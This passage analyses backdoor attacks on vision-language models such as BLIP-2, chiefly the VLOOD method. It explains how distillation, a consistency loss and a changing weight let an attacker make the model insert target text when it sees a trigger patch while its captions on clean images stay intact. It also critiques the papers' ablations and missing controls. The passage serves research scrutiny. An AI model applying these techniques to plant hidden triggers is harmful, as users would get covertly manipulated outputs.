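With the same substitute data, BadNet damaged the clean captions but did not insert the phrase into them, so a method for this setting has to prevent both the damage and the unwanted phrase.

### The benign model as teacher

Lyu and colleagues call their remedy clean knowledge preservation, or CKP. It is a form of knowledge distillation in which the benign model is the teacher and the model under attack is the student. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, and only the student changes during training. Both models receive each clean substitute image, and the loss penalises differences between their output probabilities:

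$$\mathcal{L}_{CKP} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(I,x)\,\|\,\tilde F(I,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $F$ is the teacher, $\tilde F$ is the student, and $w$ runs over all possible next tokens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, is zero when the teacher and student give the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when the student gives low probability to a token that has high probability under the teacher.

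Suppose a COCO photograph shows a dog, the caption so far is "a brown dog", and only three words could come next. The teacher gives "runs" a probability of 0.7, "walks" 0.2 and "sits" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 = 0.0851$$

Now suppose the student has started to put the target text into clean captions. It gives "bad" a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 for the other three words. Each of these is a tenth of the teacher's probability for that word, so the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, which is 27 times as large as before. The same loss therefore discourages the student both from gradually changing its style and from putting the target text in clean captions.

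The attacker can preserve normal behaviour without any Flickr8k photographs. Tuning on Flickr8k changed the benign model's weights, and those weights still determine how it captions a photograph from COCO. The attacker can't recover the original Flickr8k captions from these captions, but can observe their effect on the model's choice of words.

The attacker can compare the student with the teacher only on inputs that the attacker can give to the teacher. If the 3,000 COCO pairs include no climbers, the loss does not directly test whether the student still describes climbers as the teacher does. The attacker has to hope that agreement on other photographs carries over to photographs of climbers.

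The published formula also leaves two details open. It shows the output depending only on the image and the prompt, but the probabilities for the next token also depend on the words already in the caption. Those words presumably come from the COCO caption, as they do in the language-modelling loss. Lyu and colleagues write that they compare logits, the model's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is calculated from probabilities, so their code presumably converts the logits first.

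Distillation does not replace the ordinary loss on clean pairs. That loss still pulls the student towards the wording of COCO's human captions while distillation pulls it back towards the teacher's. If both count equally at each token, the probabilities that minimise their sum are the average of the two:

$$q(w) = \frac{h(w) + P(w)}{2}$$

Here $h(w)$ is how often the COCO captions continue with $w$ at that point, and $P(w)$ is the probability the teacher gives $w$. If the captions continue with "running" 60% of the time and the teacher gives it a probability of 10%, the student should settle at 35%. So in theory, distillation only halves the shift towards COCO's style.

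In practice the shift was too small to measure. With distillation added to the ordinary loss, the backdoored model scored 114.0 CIDEr on clean Flickr8k images, against 113.5 for the benign model. Lyu and colleagues report no experiment that used distillation without the ordinary loss on clean pairs, so their results do not show what the human captions in those pairs contribute.

### Why distillation alone erases the backdoor

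Distillation reduced the false activation rate from 0.627 to 0.000, but it also disabled the backdoor. The attack success rate fell from 0.999 to 0.000, even though training still included 3,000 triggered examples whose responses contained the target text.

Lyu and colleagues write that distillation has a strong tendency to erase the backdoor, but they do not analyse why. A likely reason is that the student starts as a copy of the teacher, which processes a photograph almost identically with or without a small patch. The first training steps that make the phrase more likely on triggered images therefore also make it more likely on clean ones. The ordinary loss penalises this only slightly, so the model can learn later to tell the two apart, but distillation penalises it immediately and heavily, so training may never get past those first steps.

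VLOOD's other new loss, conceptual consistency preservation (CCP), applies only to triggered examples and is meant to keep the rest of the caption faithful to the image. With both new losses and equal weights, the backdoor's success rate was still 0.000.

### The changing weight

Lyu and colleagues solved this problem by changing the balance between clean and triggered examples during training. The full loss is

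$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{clean} + \mathcal{L}_{CKP}\big) + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{trig} + \mathcal{L}_{CCP}\big)$$

A value of 0.5 for $\lambda$ gives both sides equal weight, and a higher value favours the triggered examples. The method updates $\lambda$ from the results of each pass through the data:

$$\lambda_{new} = \lambda + \mathrm{Impact}_{clean} - \mathrm{Impact}_{trig}$$

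To measure the clean examples' impact, the method scores the correct token at each position, adds up the scores within each response, and averages the totals over all clean examples. It does the same for the triggered examples.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the impacts are 0.70 for clean examples and 0.85 for triggered ones. The new $\lambda$ is $0.6 + 0.70 - 0.85 = 0.45$, so the weight on clean examples rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

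This is the right correction if impact measures performance, because the model is then doing worse on clean examples and needs more training on them. Lyu and colleagues describe the rule this way, but they also say they compute the score with cross-entropy, which is a loss, so a lower value is better. If 0.70 and 0.85 were losses, the model would already be doing better on clean examples, and the same update would give those examples even more weight, widening any gap between the two sides.

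The experiments with different starting values for $\lambda$ suggest that impact measures performance, although this is an inference.

| Starting value of $\lambda$ | Passes until training settled | CIDEr, clean inputs | False activation rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 115.2 | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 115.5 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 115.4 | 0.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 114.9 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
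| 1.0 | 3 | 115.0 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

When $\lambda$ starts at 1, the clean examples have no weight, so the model should soon do worse on them than on the triggered ones. If impact measures performance, the update then lowers $\lambda$ and the clean examples regain weight. If impact measures loss, $\lambda$ rises above 1, the weight on clean examples becomes negative, and training makes clean captions worse. When $\lambda$ starts at 0.2, the triggered examples are likely to lag behind, and the update gives them more weight only if impact measures performance. Since training succeeded from both starting values, the code probably follows the description in words.

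The description still seems incomplete, because nothing in the formula keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The scores are totals over all the tokens in a response, and triggered responses are longer because they contain the target text. Suppose the score is the log-probability and averages −0.5 per token for both clean and triggered responses. A clean caption of ten tokens then totals −5, and a triggered one of sixteen totals −8. The update would add 3 to $\lambda$ even though the model does equally well on both. A working version probably rescales the impacts or limits $\lambda$ in a step missing from the formula.

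The row for a starting $\lambda$ of 1 matches VLOOD's main Flickr8k result in every score, so the main experiment probably also started at 1. If $\lambda$ changes only at the end of a pass, the model spent its first pass learning from triggered examples alone, with no distillation from the teacher. Distillation would then have at least partly restored normal behaviour after the model learned the backdoor, instead of protecting it throughout. This would also explain why a high starting value needed fewer passes, since the model would have learned the backdoor before distillation could suppress it.

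### Which part protects clean inputs

Lyu and colleagues ran ablations to find out what the parts of VLOOD contribute. In some they removed a part, and in others they replaced a new loss with the ordinary loss for the same examples. The full formula already contains the ordinary loss, so such a replacement in effect counts it twice.

The table combines the results. "Distillation" means clean knowledge preservation, and "consistency loss" means conceptual consistency preservation. The names in quotation marks are Lyu and colleagues' labels. The entry "changing" in the "Replace" rows is based on the assumption that only the losses differed from the full method.

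| Losses | Weights | CIDEr, clean inputs | False activation rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss ("Default") | Equal | 111.9 | 0.627 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary loss and distillation | Equal | 114.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary loss and consistency loss | Equal | 107.6 | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary loss, distillation and consistency loss | Equal | 114.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary loss ("Default + Dynamic") | Changing | 104.0 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
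| Ordinary loss, all of it doubled ("Replace both") | Changing | 109.7 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Ordinary loss, clean half doubled, and consistency loss ("Replace CKP") | Changing | 109.5 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Ordinary loss, triggered half doubled, and distillation ("Replace CCP") | Changing | 103.7 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Full VLOOD | Changing | 115.0 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

Only the full method combines a working trigger, a false activation rate of zero and a clean CIDEr score close to the benign model's. The table is much less clear about which part deserves the credit, because two of its rows appear to contradict each other. With both new losses replaced, the formula becomes

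$$(1-\lambda)(\mathcal{L}_{clean}+\mathcal{L}_{clean}) + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{trig}+\mathcal{L}_{trig}) = 2\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{clean} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{trig}\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the loss for "Default + Dynamic". Doubling a loss doesn't change which parameters minimise it. It doubles each step in plain gradient descent, but widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps and largely cancel the doubling. The two experiments should therefore give similar results. Instead, the target text appeared for none of the clean inputs in "Default + Dynamic" and for 98.5% of them in "Replace both".

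One possible explanation is that Lyu and colleagues kept the weights equal in the replacement experiments. "Replace both" would then be twice the "Default" loss, which had a false activation rate of 0.627. That rate is closer to 0.985 but still far from it.

Chance is another possible explanation. A model writes captions by choosing likely words, so if "bad" is about as likely as the best alternative on clean images, a slight change can make the phrase appear almost always or almost never. Two runs with the same loss could then end at opposite extremes. Both explanations are inferences, and the published results aren't enough to choose between them.

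The contradiction matters because the two rows support different accounts of how VLOOD works. If the "Replace both" row is right, the target text appeared in about 98% of clean outputs in every run with changing weights and no distillation, and in none in every run with distillation. Distillation would then be what keeps the target text out of clean outputs, as Lyu and colleagues argue.

If the "Default + Dynamic" result is right, changing the weights is enough to stop false activations. Adding distillation as well brings no visible benefit, since the clean CIDEr score was 104.0 without it and 103.7 with it in "Replace CCP". Distillation would then be useful mainly for countering the false activations caused by the consistency loss, which also caused them with equal weights.

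The two runs with equal weights can't settle the question. Distillation brought the false activation rate to zero in both, but the trigger also stopped working, so there was no backdoor left to activate by mistake.

Replacing the consistency loss lowered the clean CIDEr score from 115.0 to 103.7, which is surprising because that loss applies only to triggered examples. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the loss also helps preserve meaning on clean inputs. It may do so indirectly, by changing the model's performance on triggered examples and therefore $\lambda$.

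### Clean scores that look too high

The CIDEr score of 111.9 in the "Default" row is hard to reconcile with a false activation rate of 0.627. Lyu and colleagues say they deleted the target text only from triggered outputs before scoring, so more than half of the clean captions should have scored lower for containing five irrelevant words.

Inserting the target text should have lowered the caption scores substantially. If a human caption for a photograph is "a brown dog runs across the grass", a model that writes the same sentence gets the maximum BLEU@4 score of 100. If the model inserts the target text after "dog", only one of its caption's nine four-word sequences matches the human caption, and the score falls to about 31. CIDEr should also fall sharply, because it gives heavy weight to rare phrases, and "backdoor injection" is unlikely to occur in any human caption of a Flickr8k photograph.

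If the phrase only halved a caption's CIDEr score, and the captions were otherwise as good as the benign model's, the "Default" row should show about 78 instead of 111.9. The "Replace both" row, where nearly every clean caption contained the phrase, should show about 58, but Lyu and colleagues report 109.7.

The simplest explanation, though also an inference, is that they deleted the target text from clean outputs as well, at least in these experiments. If it is correct, the clean CIDEr score measures only the rest of the caption, and a model could put the target text into every output without lowering the score. Readers would then need the false activation rate next to every clean CIDEr score.

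### How much the results vary between runs

Lyu and colleagues don't report repeating each experiment with different random starting conditions, so it is unclear how far chance could explain these differences. The nearest equivalent is their five runs with different starting values of $\lambda$, which support the full method well. The clean CIDEr scores are within 0.6 points of one another, and none of the models put the target text into clean outputs. The main result also doesn't look like the best of several attempts, since a starting value of 0.4 gave higher CIDEr scores on both clean and triggered inputs.

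Clean performance looks less stable in a test of different triggers. Lyu and colleagues placed patches of four sizes in five fixed positions and at random, for a total of 24 combinations. The clean CIDEr scores averaged 111.0, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and even the highest, 113.8, was below the 115.0 of the main experiment. One combination, a 20 by 20 pixel patch in a random position, appears to match the main setting, but it scored 111.5 on clean inputs and had an attack success rate of 0.986, compared with 0.999 in the main experiment.

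Some unreported setting may have differed between the two sets of experiments. Until someone identifies it, the gap of 3.5 points is a rough guide to how large a difference must be to matter. By that standard, the 3.1-point difference between "Default" and the full method is too small to mean much, but the 11-point difference between "Default + Dynamic" and the full method is large enough. An average of 111.0 is only 2.5 points below the benign model, so the trigger test results are consistent with the claim that VLOOD largely preserves the quality of clean captions. But Lyu and colleagues give no false activation rates for these 24 combinations, and the "Default" row suggests that a model can have a clean score of about 111 even when most of its outputs contain the target text.

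Lyu's dissertation, which appeared later in 2025, repeats the same equations and figures, so it does not resolve any of these inconsistencies.

The same caution applies to the choice of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Lyu and colleagues tried three other ways of comparing the teacher's output with the student's, and concluded from the lower clean CIDEr scores that their choice was critical. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, its symmetrical relative, the model scored 110.5. That is 4.5 points below the main result, but about the same as the average in the trigger test.

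Mean squared error scored 103.6, almost the same as "Default + Dynamic", which uses no distillation. The squared differences between small probabilities, averaged over tens of thousands of possible tokens, may have been too small to affect training. Cosine similarity scored 2.2, so the clean captions were useless. A score this low may come from a mistake in the experiment, such as training the student to be as unlike the teacher as possible, so it is weak evidence against cosine similarity itself.

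## How triggered outputs are kept faithful to the image

An attacker benefits when a triggered caption still describes the picture. Suppose the attacker wants people to visit a web address, and the backdoored model adds it to the caption for a photograph of a dog. If the rest of the caption is "a brown dog runs across the grass", a reader may take the address for a photo credit, but if it describes two men on a bus, the reader has a reason to distrust the whole caption.

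The benefit to the attacker depends on the target text. VLOOD's test phrase, "bad model with backdoor injection", would look out of place in any caption. Tran and Nguyen argue that fixed inserted text reveals an attack even when the rest of the output is coherent.

### Replacing the output or adding to it

If a model's normal output is the word sequence $s_1, \dots, s_L$, Tran and Nguyen allow two forms for the triggered output $s^*$:

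$$s^* = s_{target} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s^* = s_{1:i} \oplus s_{target} \oplus s_{i+1:L}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The target text either replaces the whole caption or goes between its first $i$ words and the rest. In "a brown dog bad model with backdoor injection runs across the grass", $i$ is 3.

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on older captioning models overwrote the caption, which erased the description of the picture. That is enough for some purposes, such as making a model refuse to answer, which is one of the goals in *BackdoorVLM*, because a refusal has no description to preserve.

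Inserting text is harder because the model has to make two unlikely transitions, from "a brown dog" to "bad" and then from "injection" back to "runs". In *TrojVLM*, Lyu and colleagues argue that training on such sentences disrupts the word associations the language model has learned. Because they freeze the language model, any disruption has to come through the vectors the Q-Former supplies. In their examples, a model trained with only the ordinary loss wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon" or repeated the target text.

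### The semantic preservation loss in TrojVLM

For TrojVLM, which uses the original training data, Lyu and colleagues add a semantic preservation loss to the ordinary one to keep the captions sensible. It compares embeddings, the numerical vectors that stand for tokens inside the language model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SP} = -C(D) - C(D_{trig}), \qquad C(E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(I,x,y)\in E}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(a_t, e_t)$$

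Here $D$ is the set of clean examples and $D_{trig}$ is the set of triggered ones. The vector $a_t$ is the embedding the model predicts at position $t$, and $e_t$ is the embedding of the correct token. The loss is lowest when $a_t$ and $e_t$ point in the same direction at every position.

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If that token is "dog" and its probability is 0.6, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "puppy" or to "bicycle". Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so a loss on embeddings can penalize "puppy" less than "bicycle". This is probably what the extra loss adds, although the experiments do not test it directly.

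The table shows the results for triggered Flickr8k images with three target texts. The benign model scored 113.5 on clean images.

| Target text | CIDEr with the loss | CIDEr without it | Attack success rate with the loss | Attack success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word ("banana") | 116.5 | 112.9 | 0.976 | 0.961 |
| A boastful sentence | 114.3 | 108.4 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| A web address | 115.6 | 113.3 | 0.988 | 0.974 |

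CIDEr was higher with the loss for all three texts, which is some evidence that the loss helps. But a model that scores 108.4 without it can't be producing nonsense very often, so the "eating a spoon" examples are probably exceptions. On OK-VQA, removing the loss lowered the score by at most 1.8 points.

An experiment in Lyu's dissertation helps explain how a model can insert the target text and still describe the picture. The researchers kept only the 1% of image tokens (the vectors that represent parts of the image) that contained the trigger and set the rest to zero. In the example given, the model wrote the boastful target sentence followed by "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". When the researchers set every image token to zero, the model wrote only the description of the man, so this seems to be a default caption. In this example, the target text depended on the trigger,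 and an accurate description would have needed the rest of the image.

A second analysis used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a model's output. In a picture of eggs on plates, it highlighted the plates for some of the Q-Former's 32 output vectors and an area that included the trigger for another. The adaptor can apparently pass on the trigger without discarding the rest of the image.

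### Conceptual consistency preservation in VLOOD

VLOOD has a similar loss, called conceptual consistency preservation, but Lyu and colleagues apply it only to triggered examples because distillation already covers the clean ones. They also replace cosine similarity with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates. For example, the L1 distance between (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6) is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

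For each triggered example, the method averages the distance over all tokens in the response. It then passes this average, $S$, through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t - e_t\rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{CCP} = \frac{1}{|D_{trig}|}\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_{trig}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

Since a distance can't be negative, the loss lies between 0.5 and 1. Lyu and colleagues say the sigmoid keeps the loss in a manageable range and provides smooth gradients. The gradient, or slope, determines how strongly training responds to a mistake. Where the sigmoid has value $\sigma$, its slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$.

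At a distance of 2, the loss is about 0.88 and the slope is 0.105, so reducing the distance by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01. At a distance of 10, the loss is about 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045, so the same reduction lowers the loss by less than 0.000005. The sigmoid therefore corrects captions least when they are furthest from their references, even though those captions need the most correction.

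Whether this matters depends on how large the distances were in training, which Lyu and colleagues do not report. BLIP-2's language models represent each token with 2,000 or more numbers. With 2,000, an average difference of 0.005 per number gives a distance of 10, and an average difference of 0.1 gives 200. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to 1 once the distance exceeds about 17. The slope is then zero, so the loss has no effect on training.

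The published formula sums over the coordinates, but the code may average over them instead, which would avoid this problem. A distance of 200 would then become 0.1, where the slope is close to its maximum of 0.25.

The L1 distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but their L1 distance is 27. If the predicted embeddings are generally longer or shorter than the reference embeddings, the distance can be large even when the model chooses the right word.

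The loss also measures faithfulness to the image only indirectly. It compares the model's output with the altered response, which contains both a human description of the image and the target text. In the running example, five of the twelve words belong to the target text, and the loss encourages the model to reproduce them as much as the other seven.

### Does the loss keep triggered captions faithful?

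If the loss works as its name suggests, replacing it should mainly make triggered captions worse. Lyu and colleagues tested this on Flickr8k by replacing one or both of VLOOD's new losses with the ordinary loss for the same examples. All scores in the table are for triggered images, and the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time in every run.

| Consistency loss | Distillation | BLEU@4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
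|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36.1 | 59.3 | 110.7 |
| Replaced | Yes | 36.3 | 59.5 | 108.8 |
| Yes | Replaced | 36.2 | 59.5 | 110.7 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 36.5 | 59.5 | 111.1 |

With distillation, replacing the consistency loss lowered CIDEr by 1.9 points but slightly raised BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L. Without distillation, replacing it raised CIDEr by 0.4 points. Both CIDEr differences are smaller than the variation in the full method, which scored between 109.8 and 112.9 on triggered images when only the starting value of $\lambda$ changed.

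With distillation still in place, replacing the consistency loss lowered the clean CIDEr score from 115.0 to 103.7. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the loss is critical in both clean and triggered conditions, but these results give little support to the claim about triggered captions.

The damage to clean captions could also come from the doubled ordinary loss on triggered examples instead of the missing consistency loss. A run that kept distillation and the changing weights but dropped the consistency loss would separate the two causes, but the researchers do not report one.

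A simpler explanation for the coherent captions is the training data. Every altered response still contains a human-written description of its image, so the ordinary loss already teaches the model to describe triggered images. The model trained with neither of the new losses had the highest triggered CIDEr score in the table.

### Alternatives to the L1 distance

Lyu and colleagues write that they also tried cosine similarity and the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.

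| Measure in the consistency loss | CIDEr, clean inputs | CIDEr, triggered inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (full VLOOD) | 115.0 | 110.7 | 0.999 |
| Cosine similarity | 104.0 | 108.5 | 0.996 |
| Labelled "L1", probably L2 | 104.0 | 5.4 | 0.861 |

Cosine similarity did about as well as L1 on triggered captions, given how much the full method's results vary, but it was again clearly worse on clean captions.

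The bottom row is weak evidence that L2 fails. Its label names the measure that VLOOD already uses, and Lyu's dissertation repeats the label. Its clean scores also match those for cosine similarity, except for 0.1 in BLEU@4, while the triggered CIDEr scores differ by more than 100 points. Someone may have copied the clean scores from one row to the other.

If the row is genuine, the sigmoid may explain it. When 2,000 numbers each differ by 0.1, the L1 distance is 200, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, but the L2 distance is about 4.5, where its slope is still about 0.011. The L2 loss could then be strong enough to ruin the triggered captions, while the L1 loss would do no harm because it had no effect on training. This would also explain why the clean CIDEr score was 115.0 with L1 but near 104 with cosine similarity, L2 and the doubled ordinary loss.

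One result counts against this explanation. When clean and triggered examples had equal weights, adding the L1 loss to the ordinary loss lowered the clean CIDEr score from 111.9 to 107.6. A loss with no slope could not have caused that drop, though chance might have. Measuring the distances during training would settle the question.

### Scoring the caption without the target text

For both TrojVLM and VLOOD, the researchers delete the target text from triggered outputs before scoring them. Otherwise, even a perfect attack would score badly, because no human caption contains the target text. The deletion matters even more in question answering, where "dog bad model with backdoor injection" gets no marks before it and may get full marks after it.

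Users see the unedited caption, with the phrase still in it. "A brown bad model with backdoor injection dog runs across the grass" gets the same score as a caption with the phrase at the end, although it is much harder to read. The scores therefore measure whether the description is preserved, not whether the whole output reads naturally.

A high caption score on triggered images can also mean that the backdoor failed, so the score is only meaningful alongside the attack success rate. If the trigger has no effect, the output contains no target text to delete, and the model is scored on an ordinary caption. In the run that combined distillation with the ordinary loss at equal weights, the triggered CIDEr score was 111.6, slightly higher than VLOOD's, but the target text never appeared.

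### The GPT-4 check

Because word-matching scores can miss differences in meaning, Lyu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare captions from the backdoored and benign models. GPT-4 had to answer "yes" if the two captions had a similar meaning, if one contained part of the other's meaning, or if one paraphrased the other. The reported score is presumably the share of "yes" answers.

VLOOD scored 0.92 on triggered images and BadNet, which uses a plain white patch, scored 0.90, a difference of two captions in a hundred. The paper doesn't give the number of captions in the sample, but with 100 independent captions per model, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 0.04. This comparison therefore doesn't show that VLOOD keeps triggered captions more faithful than BadNet does.

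GPT-4's ratings are more useful for comparing captions when the differences are large. On clean images, VLOOD scored 0.90 and BadNet 0.43, in line with their CIDEr scores of 115.0 and 50.0. The two measures can disagree when the differences are small. GPT-4 rated VLOOD's triggered captions slightly higher than its clean ones, while CIDEr scored the clean ones higher.

GPT-4 also made mistakes. It answered "no" for two captions about young girls on the grass because the girls were playing in one and dancing in the other, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge as an error. They count another "no" as correct, where one caption describes people crossing a street in front of a pharmacy's neon sign and the other describes a building with the same sign. But both captions mention the sign and its text, so the answer should arguably have been "yes" under the instruction about shared meaning.

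The prompt to GPT-4 contained only the two captions, not the photograph. If both models call a cat a dog, GPT-4 should count the captions as a match. If the backdoored model corrects the benign model's mistake, GPT-4 may count them as different. The check measures how much the backdoor changed the caption, which is not quite the same as whether the caption fits the picture.

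## Comparing the reported results with simpler attacks and with controls

Lyu and colleagues tested VLOOD on BLIP-2 with three captioning datasets (Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO) and two question-answering datasets (OK-VQA and VQAv2). They compared it with six other attacks, including BadNet, Blended, Shadowcast and their own version of AnyDoor. They also tested it on MiniGPT-4, which passes image features to its language model through a linear projection, and on InstructBLIP, a relative of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions. They report that VLOOD had a high attack success rate on both models and kept the captions faithful to the image. Both models reuse parts of BLIP-2, though, so they are not a very demanding test of whether the attack works on other designs.

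BadNet is the most useful comparison because it shows what an attacker can achieve with a plain white square and an ordinary loss, without distillation, a consistency loss or loss weights that change during training.

### The gain over a plain white patch

These are the results for BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, with COCO as the substitute data.

| Model | CIDEr, clean inputs | CIDEr, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
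| Benign | 113.5 | – |
| BadNet | 50.0 | 109.6 |
| VLOOD | 115.0 | 110.7 |

VLOOD's advantage is almost entirely on clean images, where it leads by 65 points. On triggered images, it leads by 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between its own runs with different starting values of $\lambda$. The trigger worked 99.9% of the time for both attacks.

BadNet's 50.0 is the odd number in the table. The same model described photographs more than twice as well when they had a white square on them. Substitute data alone doesn't explain this, because BadNet's triggered training examples also came from COCO. If COCO's captions had shifted the model away from the style of Flickr8k, its descriptions of triggered images should have suffered too.

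The "Default" ablation makes the number even stranger. As described, it is nearly the same attack as BadNet with a different patch, yet its clean CIDEr score was 111.9. Even if that score excludes the target text, the rest of each caption must have been almost intact.

BadNet's clean captions may have contained pieces of the target text. The false activation rate counts only captions that contain the whole target text, so it would miss "a brown dog bad model runs across the grass", which would still lose much of its CIDEr score. This is a guess, and reading a few dozen of the captions would show whether it is right.

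Whatever the cause, the 65-point lead is a poor measure of what VLOOD's new losses contribute. VLOOD's clearest gain over "Default" is keeping the target text out of clean captions, which is a real improvement but not the same as repairing captions that the substitute data had ruined.

### Blended and Shadowcast

Two of the comparison attacks, Blended and Shadowcast, did far worse than BadNet on triggered images. Both had a CIDEr score of 6.9 on triggered Flickr8k images, so apart from the target text, their captions had almost nothing to do with the pictures.

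Blended probably did badly because its trigger is a pattern that changes the whole picture instead of one small patch. The adaptor may learn to pass on only this pattern. The substitute data is probably not the cause, because Blended did just as badly with the original data in Lyu's dissertation.

Blended and Shadowcast have identical triggered scores, both here and on MiniGPT-4, which is suspicious. Two damaged models could get the same scores if they wrote the same stock caption for every triggered image, or someone may have copied one row into the other.

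Neither Blended nor Shadowcast was designed to preserve the correct description around an inserted phrase, so comparing them on this measure is unfair. Blended comes from research on image classifiers, which output only a label. Shadowcast makes small changes to the pixels of training images to spread misinformation. Tran and Nguyen describe attacks of this kind as mapping many different faces to one political label, or adding a word such as "healthy" where the picture shows something harmful. Such an attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong but believable description.

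The collapse also depends on how researchers adapt Shadowcast. When Tran and Nguyen adapted it to their own attack goal, its triggered captions on Flickr8k scored 22.67 on BLEU@4, compared with 23.62 for plain fine-tuning. We can therefore learn little about VLOOD from its large lead over Blended and Shadowcast.

### Weaker results in question answering

On clean inputs, VLOOD preserved the quality of captions better than the quality of answers. It lowered BLIP-2's score from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. BadNet lowered the OK-VQA score by 7.6 points, only 2.0 more than VLOOD did.

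The drop on OK-VQA is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. If Lyu and colleagues used all 5,046 questions in the validation set, the standard error of an average score is at most about 0.7 points. VLOOD's lead of 2.0 points over BadNet is less certain, because retraining either model could change its score, and the standard error doesn't include that variation.

Lyu describes VLOOD as maintaining good performance on clean questions, which is generous for a model that has lost an eighth of its OK-VQA score. A user who also had the benign model could detect the loss with an ordinary test set, without knowing the trigger.

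Three things could plausibly explain the difference between the tasks, though nobody has separated their effects. Distillation compares the two models at every token of the response, so it makes about ten comparisons in a caption but only one or two in a short answer. Exact matching also makes the VQA score more sensitive to small changes of wording. Finally, the substitute questions are of a different kind, as the comparison of OK-VQA with VQAv2 showed.

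It isn't clear that substitute data causes most of the loss. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran BadNet on BLIP-2, assuming the attacker has the training data. The OK-VQA score fell from 45.2 to 39.5, almost exactly the loss reported for VLOOD without that data. In Lyu's dissertation, however, BadNet with the original data caused no loss. The two BadNet results can't both be typical, and the loss from using substitute data looks large or small depending on which one is the baseline.

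### The missing control

Lyu and colleagues do not report a control that could separate the harm done by the data from the harm done by the backdoor. The control would be the benign Flickr8k model, tuned further on the same 3,000 COCO pairs without the trigger or the target text.

Let $B$ be the benign model's score on clean inputs, $C$ the score of this control, and $A$ the score of the backdoored model. The total loss then splits in two:

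$$B - A = (B - C) + (C - A)$$

$B - C$ is the drop in score from tuning on foreign data, which any user who did the same would see. $C - A$ is the drop from the backdoor. For VLOOD on OK-VQA, $B - A$ is 5.6 points. If the control scored 40, then 5.0 of those points would come from the data, and VLOOD would be nearly as good as harmless tuning on the same examples. If the control scored 45, all 5.6 points would come from the backdoor.

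VLOOD's best result in captioning is a clean score of 115.0, slightly above the benign model's 113.5. A backdoor shouldn't improve captions, so if the difference isn't chance, the extra training on COCO probably caused it. If a control with the same extra training but no backdoor scored 118, that would mean the backdoor lowered the score by three points.

A control trained on only the 3,000 clean pairs would get half as many training steps per pass as VLOOD. A closer match would keep the triggered copies but leave their captions unaltered, so that the model would train on the same pictures, patches included, without the target text. Running this control with and without distillation would also show whether distillation protects the model from foreign data in general or only from the side effects of the backdoor.

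*BackdoorVLM* also lacks a control model tuned on clean data. LLaVA-1.5 scored 106.1 CIDEr before tuning and about 126 after tuning on data that contained an attack, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the backdoor improved the captions.

### A re-run with a different attack goal

In *Phantasia* (April 2026), Tran and Nguyen compared VLOOD with BadVLM, their adaptation of BadNet. BadVLM is plain fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and altered examples. They changed VLOOD's goal to match their own. In captioning, the backdoored model had to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene instead of inserting a phrase. In question answering, it had to name the most prominent colours.

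Every method produced the slogan for all triggered images, so the attack itself was easy. The table gives BLEU@4 for captioning and the VQA score for question answering, both on clean inputs.

| Model and dataset | BadVLM | VLOOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, Flickr8k | 24.73 | 25.81 | +1.08 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 15.81 | 15.73 | −0.08 |
| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 23.28 | 24.60 | +1.32 |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 27.13 | 27.61 | +0.48 |
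| BLIP, VQAv2 | 58.66 | 54.96 | −3.70 |
| BLIP, OK-VQA | 33.62 | 32.42 | −1.20 |
| BLIP-2, OK-VQA | 32.88 | 28.31 | −4.57 |
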